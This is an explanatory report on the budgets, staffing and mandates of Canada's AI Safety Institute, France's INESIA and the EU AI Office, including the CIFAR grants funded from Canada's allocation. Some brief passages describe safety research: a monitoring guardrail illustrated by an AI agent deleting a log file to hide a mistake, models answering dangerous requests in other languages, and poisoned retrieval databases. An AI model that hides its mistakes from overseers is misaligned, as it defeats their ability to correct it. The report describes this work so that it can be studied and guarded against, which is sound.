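# Budgets and staffing of Canada's AI Safety Institute, France's INESIA and the EU AI Office

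## The three bodies and how their resources are counted

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, France's INESIA and the European AI Office are public bodies that study or oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Canada, France and the European Union created them between January 2024 and January 2025, and all three belong to the same international network of AI safety institutes. All three work on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots, but none works only on these. The Canadian institute funds research and tests models, INESIA coordinates evaluation work by existing French agencies, and the AI Office has legal powers to regulate the companies that provide models.

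### What each body is and what it may do

The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024, with an initial C$50 million over five years. Ministers justified it by the risk of people misusing AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference, and by the hope that Canadians who trust the technology will adopt it (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The institute is an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. It oversees a research agenda and deals with partners abroad, while much of the research happens elsewhere, in two streams. In one, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, funds Canadian and foreign experts to work on AI safety questions. In the other, the National Research Council, the federal government's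 own research organisation, runs projects that the government directs, for instance on cybersecurity or with safety institutes in other countries.

The mandate is less clear about how much testing the institute does itself. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported at the launch that the mandate includes testing models, and the OECD, which keeps a register of AI policies, lists technical evaluation of advanced models first among the institute's core activities. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the description published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), is more modest, mentioning joint testing with foreign counterparts and guidance for developers, users and the public. The published mandate gives the institute no power to fine companies or demand their models. The institute works with developers by agreement, such as the memorandum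 of understanding with the Canadian AI company Cohere cited in ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister.

INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, dates from 31 January 2025. It has no dedicated budget and no legal personality, so it cannot itself employ people or sign contracts. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at the computer science institute Inria, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the member bodies work together under a common strategy. The members are Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. Two parts of the central administration lead the group, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise. LNE (2025) lists INESIA's three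 missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. LNE also describes the institute as "supported by France2030", the state's investment plan, but gives no amount.

INESIA's regulatory mission sets it apart from most safety institutes. Le Voyer stressed that it works within the framework of the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence, and so covers every kind of system the law is meant to regulate, including those that are neither generative nor especially advanced. INESIA is supposed to supply measures, methods and test protocols for the law's requirements on matters such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. It helps the regulator but has no enforcement role. The French government, like the Canadian one, has also argued for its institute in terms of trust. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025),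 a government dossier from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, includes INESIA among the resources France needs to create confidence in AI.

The AI Office is the oldest of the three. The European Commission created it with the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. At that point the EU's legislators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act but had not yet adopted it, and the Commission wanted preparations to start as soon as possible. The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology, not a separate agency, and a footnote to the decision specifies that it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules.

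The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two bodies lack. Through it, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. The AI Act puts extra duties on models judged to pose systemic risk, and the office's AI safety unit assesses and oversees the most capable models. Regulation is only part of the office's work. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it employs more than 125 people in six units, several of which promote the use of AI in fields such as health and robotics.

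### What governments promised at the summits

The idea of a government institute for AI safety spread through a series of international summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and used it to launch its AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute as the first in the world. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had put funding for the taskforce that became the institute at £100 million, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

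Canada, France and the EU made a much vaguer promise. They took part in a session on safety testing, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that the governments there planned to put public money into testing models and studying their safety, but only "depending on their circumstances". It gives no sums, staff numbers or deadlines. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the wording is firmer. Participating countries "committed" to develop state-led evaluation, but the condition about circumstances remains, so each government can decide how much is enough.

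Individual statements at Bletchley added little about budgets or staffing. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, welcomed the British institute and offered the knowledge of Canada's AI institutes, without mentioning money. Canada did join an £80 million collaboration with the UK, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others at the summit, but the money was for AI projects in Africa, not a Canadian safety institute. France was to host a later summit. For the EU, von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, described a future AI Office that would oversee the most advanced models and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She argued that independent scientists need public funding and access to the best supercomputers, and pointed to two in Europe that start-ups and testers could already use. She did not say how many people the office would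 have or what it would cost.

Like the first summit, the second, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced agreement but no money. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore had safety institutes by then, and the EU had its AI Office with a safety unit. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders including those of Canada, France and the EU praised the creation of such bodies and said they aimed to develop an international network. The accompanying declaration, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports safety institutes, research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". That wording is broad enough to cover a research funder, a coordinating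 group and a regulator, which is roughly what Canada, France and the EU respectively set up.

The summits explain the timing of the Canadian and French launches better than they explain the institutes' resources. Canada announced its institute about a week before the new network first met, in San Francisco, and the money came from a C$2.4 billion package for AI in the 2024 federal budget. France announced INESIA just before a week of events around the Paris summit of February 2025. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) connects the institute to the priorities of the Seoul declaration and to France's place in the network. The Commission tied the AI Office's creation to the passage of the AI Act, so the office would probably have appeared at about the same time without any summit.

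### Six ways of counting

No summit set a common way to count resources, so each government has reported its own differently. The usual measures include three for money and three for staff.

The C$50 million is an allocation, which is money that a government sets aside for a purpose before any of it is spent. It shows what the government intended at the time, and that can change. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit court, describes such a change in the second phase of the country's AI strategy. After the government announced that phase in November 2021, its priorities, budget and timetable shifted considerably as public finances tightened and ministers moved resources towards generative AI. The sum that reached researchers therefore differed from the 2021 figure.

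An award is money promised to a named project or researcher, often paid over several years. It is firmer than an allocation because a specific recipient expects the money. Actual spending is money already paid out, such as for grants, salaries or computing time. It is usually the hardest of the three for outsiders to establish, because governments tend to publicise allocations and awards when they make them but report spending later, in accounts that may not separate a small institute from its parent department.

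A post is a funded position, whether filled or vacant. Headcount is the number of people working in a body on a given date, whatever their hours or contract, so two half-time people count as two. Redeployment means filling a post by moving someone who already works elsewhere in the same administration.

Redeployment matters most for the AI Office, because the Commission wrote it into the founding decision. Under Article 8, the office's officials come from within the directorate-general, where they either already work on the subject or move over from other tasks. Salaries for staff on other kinds of EU contract come from money redeployed within the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund for digital technology, which also pays the office's operating costs. The Commission's yearly allocation of staff could change this arrangement. But as founded, the office could grow without the Commission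 growing, by taking officials away from other tasks in the directorate-general.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a government announces an institute for bridge safety and sets aside €40 million for it over five years. Two years later, the institute has 21 staff and has promised €18 million to university engineers. It has spent €9 million, of which €6 million went to those engineers as first instalments and €3 million to salaries and rent. A minister might cite the €40 million, the research director the €18 million, an auditor the €9 million and a journalist the 21 staff. All four figures are accurate, but a reader's idea of the institute's size will depend heavily on which one they see. If 15 of the staff came from the transport ministry, the state has hired only six new people.

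Differences in the period covered and the staff counted make these figures as hard to compare as differences in definitions do. A five-year total looks large beside an annual budget. A headcount for the whole AI Office includes people who promote AI in hospitals, so it is a poor guide to how many staff could examine a new model from a large developer.

### Why a regulator and a research funder need different staff

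A research funder can buy most of its expertise from outside. In Canada, a council of researchers and representatives of the partner organisations guides the programme that CIFAR runs, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). An international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, initially guided the programme's priorities. The staff of such a programme have to draft calls for proposals, find competent reviewers, manage grant agreements and notice when a project has stalled, while the scientists they fund stay on the payrolls of universities and laboratories. A few capable administrators can therefore direct a lot of research, so a small headcount is not a sign of failure.

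As a regulator, the AI Office has less freedom to give its work to outside researchers. The Commission gave it the tasks of collecting complaints and alerts, investigating possible breaches, evaluating models and helping to prepare formal decisions. This requires engineers who can test a model and judge a developer's answers to technical questions, and lawyers who can turn the findings into a decision that would survive a court challenge. Both groups have to handle information that companies regard as secret. The Commission describes the office's staff as a mix of technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office alerts, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency works with it on evaluation. But the Commission cannot give a university a grant to decide whether a company has broken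 the law, so vacancies among the office's engineers and lawyers directly limit enforcement, however large the budget.

The Canadian institute only partly fits the funder's pattern, because testing models also takes engineers, whether they work in the department, at the National Research Council or for a partner abroad. INESIA fits neither pattern. Its evaluators belong to the member agencies and have other duties there, so the most useful figure would be the share of their working time spent on INESIA. That share can't be worked out from an allocation or from the combined headcount of the four agencies.

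## How Canada's C$50 million is divided and what the 2026 strategy promised

### From the 2024 budget to the launch

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced the Canadian institute's C$50 million in Montreal in April 2024, on a tour to preview the federal budget. The institute opened seven months later. The Logic reported that the money was part of a C$2.4 billion AI package and that the institute would assess the damage "advanced or nefarious" systems might do. The rest of the package had little to do with safety research. ISED summarised its aims as more computing capacity, faster adoption of AI and skills training for workers.

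The finance minister presented the budget on 16 April. It proposed C$50 million for the institute over five years, starting in 2024–25, according to the text reproduced by Librarianship.ca, a Canadian library news site. Canada's fiscal year runs from April to March, so the five years end in March 2029. The government would settle the institute's final design after consulting interested groups and foreign partners. The budget proposed a separate C$5.1 million for an AI and Data Commissioner to begin enforcing a planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, so the C$50 million was not meant to cover enforcement. The bill was still stalled in a parliamentary committee when the institute opened.

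The act implementing the budget became law on 20 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The institute launched on 12 November, with less than five months of the first fiscal year left.

The institute's C$50 million is about 2% of the C$2.4 billion package and averages C$10 million a year over five years. The budget gives the institute's total, duration and starting year, but no yearly amounts. The money is unlikely to be split equally, because an office that opens in November can hardly spend a full year's money by March. If the institute spent C$3 million in the first year and could keep the remainder for later, the other four years would average C$11.75 million. The C$10 million average is therefore a reasonable guide to the institute's scale, but not to its spending in any particular year.

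The department that houses the institute also plans to cut spending. *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2026-27 Departmental Plan* sets out reductions of C$723.8 million in 2026–27, C$795 million in 2027–28 and C$936.5 million in 2028–29, the last three years of the institute's original funding. The first cuts the department made public fall on big industrial programmes, such as the Net Zero Accelerator, and not on AI safety. Still, the reduction for 2026–27 alone is more than fourteen times the institute's five-year allocation, and a small office in a shrinking department may find it hard to get extra posts.

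### Who holds the money

The clearest figure on how the C$50 million is divided comes from a news article in The Logic, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), which reported that CIFAR would receive C$27 million, or 54% of the total. This share pays for projects that bring together computer scientists and social scientists from around the country. It also subsidises the three national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, so that they can hire staff scientists to work on safety.

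That leaves C$23 million, or 46%, for everything else. The launch release names two recipients of this money, the institute's office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) and the National Research Council, but gives no amount for either. ISED's briefing note for the minister doesn't split the money either, but it does explain the arrangements. CIFAR has a contribution agreement, under which the government pays an outside organisation for agreed purposes. The National Research Council has a memorandum of understanding with the institute, which is an agreement between two parts of the federal government.

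| Holder | Role | Share of the C$50 million |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Research that scientists propose | C$27 million (54%) |
| National Research Council | Projects that the government directs | Part of the remaining C$23 million |
| Office in the innovation department | Policy coordination and international work | Part of the remaining C$23 million |

According to Hemmadi, the three national institutes' subsidies come out of CIFAR's share rather than a separate one. In July 2025, the government also announced a C$1 million contribution, through CIFAR, to alignment research at the British institute (Government of Canada, 2025).

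However the office and the National Research Council divide the C$23 million, it limits the size of the government side, because it averages only C$4.6 million a year. If they spent all of it on people, at an assumed C$150,000 per person per year for salary and overheads, they could employ about 30. Any spending on computing, travel or equipment would reduce that number. According to the briefing note, the council has 13 projects so far. If it received the entire C$23 million and started no more projects, each would get an average of less than C$1.8 million over five years. The true average must be lower, because the office has costs too.

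These limits would not hold if the department or the National Research Council added money from its regular budget. Government scientists often work on several projects at once, and the C$50 million might not include salaries the council already pays. The published allocation would then understate the effort that goes into AI safety. The institute would also have less control over researchers paid by the council, because the council could move them to other work.

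### The institute's own staff

The government's main public documents on the institute, including the launch release, the briefing note and the passage on the institute in the 2026 national AI strategy, give no staffing figures. Neither the release nor the note names a director. The release calls the office "dedicated", which suggests that at least some officials work there full time. The briefing note lists its duties as policy coordination and international engagement, so it may consist largely of policy officials, with few people who could test a model themselves.

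Elissa Strome, the best-known person connected with the institute's research, works at CIFAR, a charity, as the executive director responsible for Canada's national AI strategy. That post doesn't make her the head of the government office. She told Hemmadi at the launch which risks the research programme would study, and The Logic has since described her CIFAR post in the same way.

Even a published headcount of the office would leave out the National Research Council's scientists and the researchers CIFAR funds. Including them all would also be misleading, since a professor with a grant may spend only one day a week on the institute's topic.

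Canada has also arranged to exchange staff with other countries. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, which predates the institute's launch, commits both governments to share computing resources and to make secondments (temporary postings from one institute to the other) easier. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (March 2026) provides for cooperation between the two countries' institutes. An experienced tester on loan from London could matter a good deal to a small office, but an agreement to allow secondments does not show that anyone has moved.

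### Testing with other institutes and with Cohere

At the launch, the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to ask for access to systems before their release, a senior official told Hemmadi. The British and American institutes were further ahead. Eight large developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their systems before release, though it later had trouble getting access. In August 2024, the American institute announced an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic.

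Canada has so far done much of its testing jointly with others. According to the briefing note, which covers events up to November 2025, the institute and its foreign partners published results from a joint test and an inventory of risk assessment tools at the Paris summit in February 2025. The institute has also taken part in multilingual model evaluations led by Singapore and the UK, contributing in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. These tests are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Testers need fluent speakers to judge the answers, and Canada can supply them fairly cheaply because it has large immigrant communities.

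The 13 projects at the National Research Council include both testing and other research. They cover deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of AI agents that act on their own, and new benchmarks and evaluations for models. The institute also leads the international network's research on AI-generated content with Australia, and it hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver. That is a respectable amount of activity for a body in its first year or so, but the note mentions no case in which the institute tested a leading company's model before release or ran a large evaluation alone. Joint exercises let a small institute learn methods and share costs, but whoever leads them makes much of the choice about which models and risks to test.

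The institute's main published link to a developer is with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. The government and Cohere made two agreements within a few months in 2025. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported that under the first, made in June, the company would collaborate with the institute on AI research and help change how the government operates.

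The second was a memorandum of understanding in August, which BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* described as non-binding. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, signed it together with the minister for government transformation, and it mainly covered the use of Cohere's tools in the public service. According to CP24's *Ottawa signs agreement with Canadian AI startup* (2025), its aims were to promote Canadian AI technology and explore how AI could improve government operations, and they did not include safety testing.

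The minister's briefing note nevertheless cites a recent memorandum with Cohere as an example of the institute's partnerships on "AI safety research and testing". The note may be referring to the June partnership, or the August memorandum may have a safety component that the news reports left out. Either way, the note lists no budget, staff or completed test for the agreement. Cohere can fairly be counted as a willing partner, but the agreement isn't yet evidence that the institute has examined a Canadian model.

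Cohere's view of testing helps explain why. Before the launch, Melika Carroll, the company's head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi that testing takes up start-ups' time and resources. She thought they would be more likely to take part if the tests covered customers' concerns, such as privacy, security and bias. Because the institute has no legal powers, developers can decline to take part, so it has to take these preferences seriously. The risk is that testing shifts towards what helps a company sell and away from dangers such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which ministers cited when they set up the institute. The government is also in an awkward position, because it is promoting Cohere, considering its products for the public service and relying on it as a partner in safety research.

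### Is the 2026 pledge new money?

On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched *AI for All*, a national AI strategy that again includes C$50 million for the institute. The amount is the same as in 2024, so the government may have been announcing the same money twice. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* commits the government to "invest $50 million to expand the capabilities" of the institute. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations" of AI models.

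The wording suggests that the institute's C$50 million is new money. The 2024 budget set money aside to create an institute, whereas the 2026 strategy sets money aside to expand the existing one. The strategy also generally labels funds that the government had already announced. For example, it attributes C$50 million for a job-matching service and C$159 million for intellectual property programmes to "Budget 2025". The institute's C$50 million has no such label. However, the strategy describes C$700 million for affordable computing as "additional" and does not use that word for the institute's money.

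Journalists covering the launch treated the C$50 million as new funding. *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) listed the institute among existing programmes that the strategy would top up. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) included the C$50 million in more than C$200 million of commitments to the country's AI research bodies.

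A third report, iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026), put the strategy's new spending at about C$2.86 billion, excluding everything already announced. It lists C$50 million for the institute and eight other items, ranging from C$30 million for coding lessons to C$500 million for a regional AI programme, which together come to C$1.66 billion. Adding the strategy's C$700 million for computing and its C$500 million fund for growing technology companies gives exactly C$2.86 billion, but only if the institute's money counts as new. The outlet is a minor one and may have misread the strategy, and reporters counted differently, since Riehl's total was C$2.3 billion. But this count agrees with the strategy's wording, and nothing in the strategy ties the C$50 million to the 2024 allocation. The government therefore most probably promised a second C$50 million on top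 of the first.

The period for the second sum is less clear. The strategy sets some targets for 2031 and others for 2034, but it gives no period or yearly amounts for its pledge to the institute. The period matters for hiring, because an office that can count on money for five years can offer better jobs than one that gets a single large payment. The table shows what the institute would spend each year over several possible periods if it spent the money evenly.

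| Reading of the 2026 pledge | Total since 2024 | Average per year, April 2026 to March 2029 | After March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the 2024 money | C$50 million | C$10 million | Nothing announced |
| New money over three years from April 2026 | C$100 million | C$26.7 million | Nothing announced |
| New money over five years from April 2026 | C$100 million | C$20 million | C$10 million a year until March 2031 |
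| Renewal for five years from April 2029 | C$100 million | C$10 million | C$10 million a year until March 2034 |

A renewal starting in 2029 looks unlikely. The original funding had almost three years left in June 2026, and the strategy's references to expanding the institute's capabilities would make little sense if the extra money arrived only after the original funding ran out. Under either of the two middle readings, the institute's annual resources would at least double.

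It is also unclear how the second C$50 million will be divided, because the pledge mentions neither CIFAR nor the National Research Council. If the government kept to the 2024 proportions, CIFAR would get another C$27 million. However, the emphasis on evaluating models and tracking risks suggests that more of the money may go to the government side, which has had the smaller share until now. Publishing evaluations of advanced models would require engineers, computing time and access to the models, and C$4.6 million a year doesn't buy much of these.

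The strategy may add to the institute's work as well as its budget. It promises a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, cooperation with leading AI companies against cyber threats, and shared evaluation standards with allied countries. It doesn't assign these tasks to the institute, but few other federal bodies have the relevant expertise. The institute's C$50 million is about 1.7% of the strategy's new spending, slightly less than its share of the 2024 package. The strategy gives the same amount to a programme for artists and other creators who use AI.

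### Whether Parliament has provided the money

A strategy cannot authorise spending in Canada. Departments need an appropriation, Parliament's legal permission to spend a given amount, and they usually get it one year at a time through spending bills. Parliament also funds the first C$50 million in annual portions under a five-year plan, so a later government could reduce what remains.

The second C$50 million had no obvious place in the government's finances when Carney announced it. Global News (2026) reported in April that the spring economic update, a smaller financial statement between budgets, outlined the strategy's six pillars but proposed no funding for them. The next opportunity to propose funding was Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), dated 5 November. According to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026), the government proposed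 financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada and money for digital regulation and AI governance. The AI governance money could go to the institute, but it could also go to a privacy regulator or the planned certification programme.

The introduction to Department of Finance Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget's chapter on security, mentions the safe and responsible use of AI among the government's current efforts. Its opening list of new measures covers defence, online safety and disaster preparedness, but not the institute. This omission is weak evidence that the government dropped the pledge, because a list of highlights could easily leave out a C$50 million item in a budget that includes billions for the armed forces.

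Even a line in the budget would not be enough to give the institute the money. In 2024, the act implementing the budget received royal assent about nine weeks after the budget, and a similar interval this time would last until January 2027. As of early December 2026, the second C$50 million is therefore best treated as a pledge, and the institute's only firm funding is what remains of the original allocation.

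## What Canada's research program has funded

CIFAR's research programme holds more than half of the Canadian institute's original C$50 million. This is the easiest part of the budget to trace because CIFAR names the researchers it funds and publishes most of the amounts. By the end of March 2026, it had announced 24 projects worth a little over C$4 million.

### How the programme works

According to the federal grants record from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, CIFAR's C$27 million agreement runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The money can pay for infrastructure, training and technology transfer as well as research.

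The programme's co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on security and privacy in machine learning, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who studies how to regulate AI. According to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024), they provide scientific leadership and chair the programme's research council. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) names the nine other members, who come from CIFAR, the National Research Council, the three national AI institutes and the University of British Columbia. The council meets monthly by video, and CIFAR offered members a small annual honorarium.

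CIFAR makes two main kinds of grant. Catalyst Projects are small grants for new ideas, and Solution Networks are larger ones for teams that build a tool or a practice for others to use. The first Catalyst call, in early 2025, offered up to C$100,000 for up to a year. CIFAR wanted social scientists and humanities scholars to lead the work funded by the second. That call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years to one or two lead researchers with faculty positions at Canadian universities. They could spend up to 20% of the grant, or C$14,000 a year, on computing. That rules out large experiments on advanced models unless the computing comes from elsewhere.

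A Solution Network has two co-directors and up to four other members, at least one of them from a national AI institute. Members may come from government or industry, but CIFAR pays them no stipend. The call, reproduced in Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), excludes purely technical proposals, such as those for better machine learning algorithms, and projects whose main goal is to advance a field of study.

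In the second Catalyst round, the council and outside experts judged the proposals. Potential impact on society counted for 35% of the score, originality and significance for 25%, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. If the first round worked the same way, the council had to judge a proposal from one of its own members, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who leads one of the first ten projects. CIFAR's announcements of the council and the grants don't mention a rule for such cases, though some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small.

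### Known and emerging risks first

The programme's first guide to topics was Yoshua Bengio's international safety report, but the directors gave some of its risks priority over others. They said at a webinar that they would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy and discrimination, and turn later to the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). They left out AI's environmental effects to save resources and keep the focus on safety.

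The directors justified this programme mainly by the need for people to trust AI. Régis argued that people won't adopt AI unless they think it is safe, and Papernot called safety a prerequisite for adoption. Papernot also pointed to gaps in what researchers know about current systems. For example, existing privacy technology doesn't protect health records well enough from general-purpose AI, and nobody understands the consequences of training models on data that other models produced.

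These are good reasons to study present risks, but they do little to justify postponing work on existential risks. The choice seems to have drawn little direct criticism. An obvious objection is that methods for controlling very capable systems may take years to develop, so if work starts late, they could be unavailable when needed. CIFAR had also promised at the launch to address both short-term and long-term risks. But C$27 million can't pay for everything, and existing harms are easier to measure.

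The directors didn't apply the order strictly. Several of the first ten projects are about aligning AI with human values or supervising AI agents, which would matter at least as much for future systems as for present ones.

The government later put far more money into this kind of work outside CIFAR. *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reports that Canada is investing C$150 million in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Bengio that is working on a new kind of AI model. That is more than five times the funding for CIFAR's whole programme. Germany is adding €100 million. The announcement came in September 2026, amid warnings from AI leaders about existential risks.

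### What C$100,000 buys

CIFAR originally planned to fund up to six Catalyst Projects in the first round (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*), but it chose ten. Each received C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, June 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Assuming a postdoctoral researcher costs C$75,000 a year, the grant covers one for the full year and a second for four months, with nothing left for equipment. The professors' universities pay their salaries.

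Bengio's project is about the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. A chatbot's explanation of its answer may sound plausible without describing what produced the answer. Bengio plans to use generative flow networks, a type of neural network that learns to sample possibilities in proportion to a score. If three explanations score 6, 3 and 1, such a network should produce them about 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a method that looks only for the best explanation would keep returning the first. The long-term aim is a guardrail that monitors AI agents. For example, an agent might ask to delete a log file. The reason may be to free up disk space, but if there is a 30% chance that the agent is hiding a mistake, the guardrail could stop it and call a person.

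The CIPHER project, led by Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina, is much closer to a finished product. They are building a tool that detects foreign interference in domestic politics by combining the judgement of human experts with AI that handles several kinds of media. Civil society organisations around the world are meant to use it once the researchers have trained the model. C$100,000 can pay for much of the development, but hardly for years of maintenance and support in many countries.

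Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto works on chemistry laboratories in which AI and robots run experiments with little human help. A wrong instruction could mix the wrong chemicals. His safety design uses a physical black box, like an aeroplane's, to record what happens, and several AI agents to monitor the work. It also includes a digital twin, a computer model that tracks conditions in the laboratory.

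The other seven projects cover:

- false information planted in the databases behind search and chatbots
- explicit images and memorised private data in image generators
- debate as a way to teach AI agents to reason about social norms
- automated searches for weaknesses in language models
- safety checks for AI in robots, software and self-driving cars
- programmers' control over AI coding tools
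- formal rules for AI agents in organisations (McIlraith's project)

### The larger grants and the 2026 awards

In November 2025, CIFAR announced its first two Solution Networks on AI safety, with C$700,000 each over two years. One will develop a free, open-source tool to help judges, lawyers and people without a lawyer spot AI-generated evidence and invented material in court documents (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Maura Grossman, one of the network's directors, wants the tool to recognise when its results are uncertain.

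The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, which can lead to censorship on social media. The team will create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, and volunteers in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and models. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, pays part of the cost.

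The two safety networks average C$350,000 a year each, more than CIFAR's published general rules would suggest. Under those rules, each co-director receives C$60,000 a year and each other member C$25,000, with up to C$60,000 a year for developing the solution, so a full team of six would get up to C$280,000 a year. CIFAR also promises support for meetings under the general rules, which may account for some of the difference.

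CIFAR made two more sets of awards in early 2026. In February, through a British-led scheme, it funded four projects on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In March, it funded a second Catalyst cohort of eight projects, although the call had expected at most six. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) gives only the combined amount, which can't be more than C$1.12 million because the call capped funding at C$140,000 per project.

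| Announced | Grant | Projects | Amount per project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst, first round | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for one year | C$660,000 |
| March 2026 | Catalyst, second round | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | Over C$1 million |

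The March projects differ a lot from the first ten. Three of them deal with persuasion and misinformation. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will test whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' political attitudes more than a single conversation does. Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson will try out AI systems that detect biased information during public consultations. A team led by Jean-François Godbout will study how well AI corrects false beliefs in English and French.

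Two projects apply economics. Clemens Possnig's team is looking for ways to let communities steer a model's behaviour, including voting methods that record how strongly people feel. Jesse Perla's team is designing a system to certify AI for particular professional roles in fields such as healthcare or finance. Michael Inzlicht will examine whether a chatbot's apparent empathy leads patients and clinicians to trust it too much. Victoria Lemieux and her partners are developing a model of AI governance led by Indigenous communities. Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin want to build an understanding of social norms and institutions into language models.

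Some researchers are involved in more than one project, so the programme has brought slightly fewer separate groups into the field than it has funded projects. Jin also has one of the February grants, and Ebrahim Bagheri, who co-directs the courts network, had a Catalyst grant in the first round.

### The partnership with the United Kingdom

The British-led scheme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (the British institute's current name). When the Government of Canada (2025) announced its C$1 million contribution on 30 July 2025, the fund was worth C$29 million (£15.9 million), so Canada's share was about 3%. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put the fund at more than £27 million by February 2026, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. That reduces Canada's share to about 2%.

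Canada's contribution was up to C$1 million for Canadian research, according to Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. The money appears to come from CIFAR's C$27 million rather than a separate fund, since Amii (2026) and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, both attribute the grants to the CIFAR programme. Two of the four grant holders are fellows at Amii, an institute in Edmonton.

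CIFAR may extend the four grants for a second year. Extending all of them at the same rate would raise the total from C$660,000 to C$1.32 million, so the announced C$1 million is enough to extend only two. Each grant is less than a tenth of the scheme's £1 million ceiling per project. But the researchers also get computing resources and expert support, which may be worth more to some of them than a larger grant.

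One of the four, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, will adapt statistical tools for rare events to estimate how often models fail, a problem for every body that tests them. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of catching it, yet a service with millions of users would produce such answers every day. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, studies whether corrective training after a model's release reliably fixes bad behaviour. Jin uses game theory to look for provable limits on what groups of AI agents will do. Yonatan Kahn studies how AI learns, using data from simulated particle physics, where the right answers are known.

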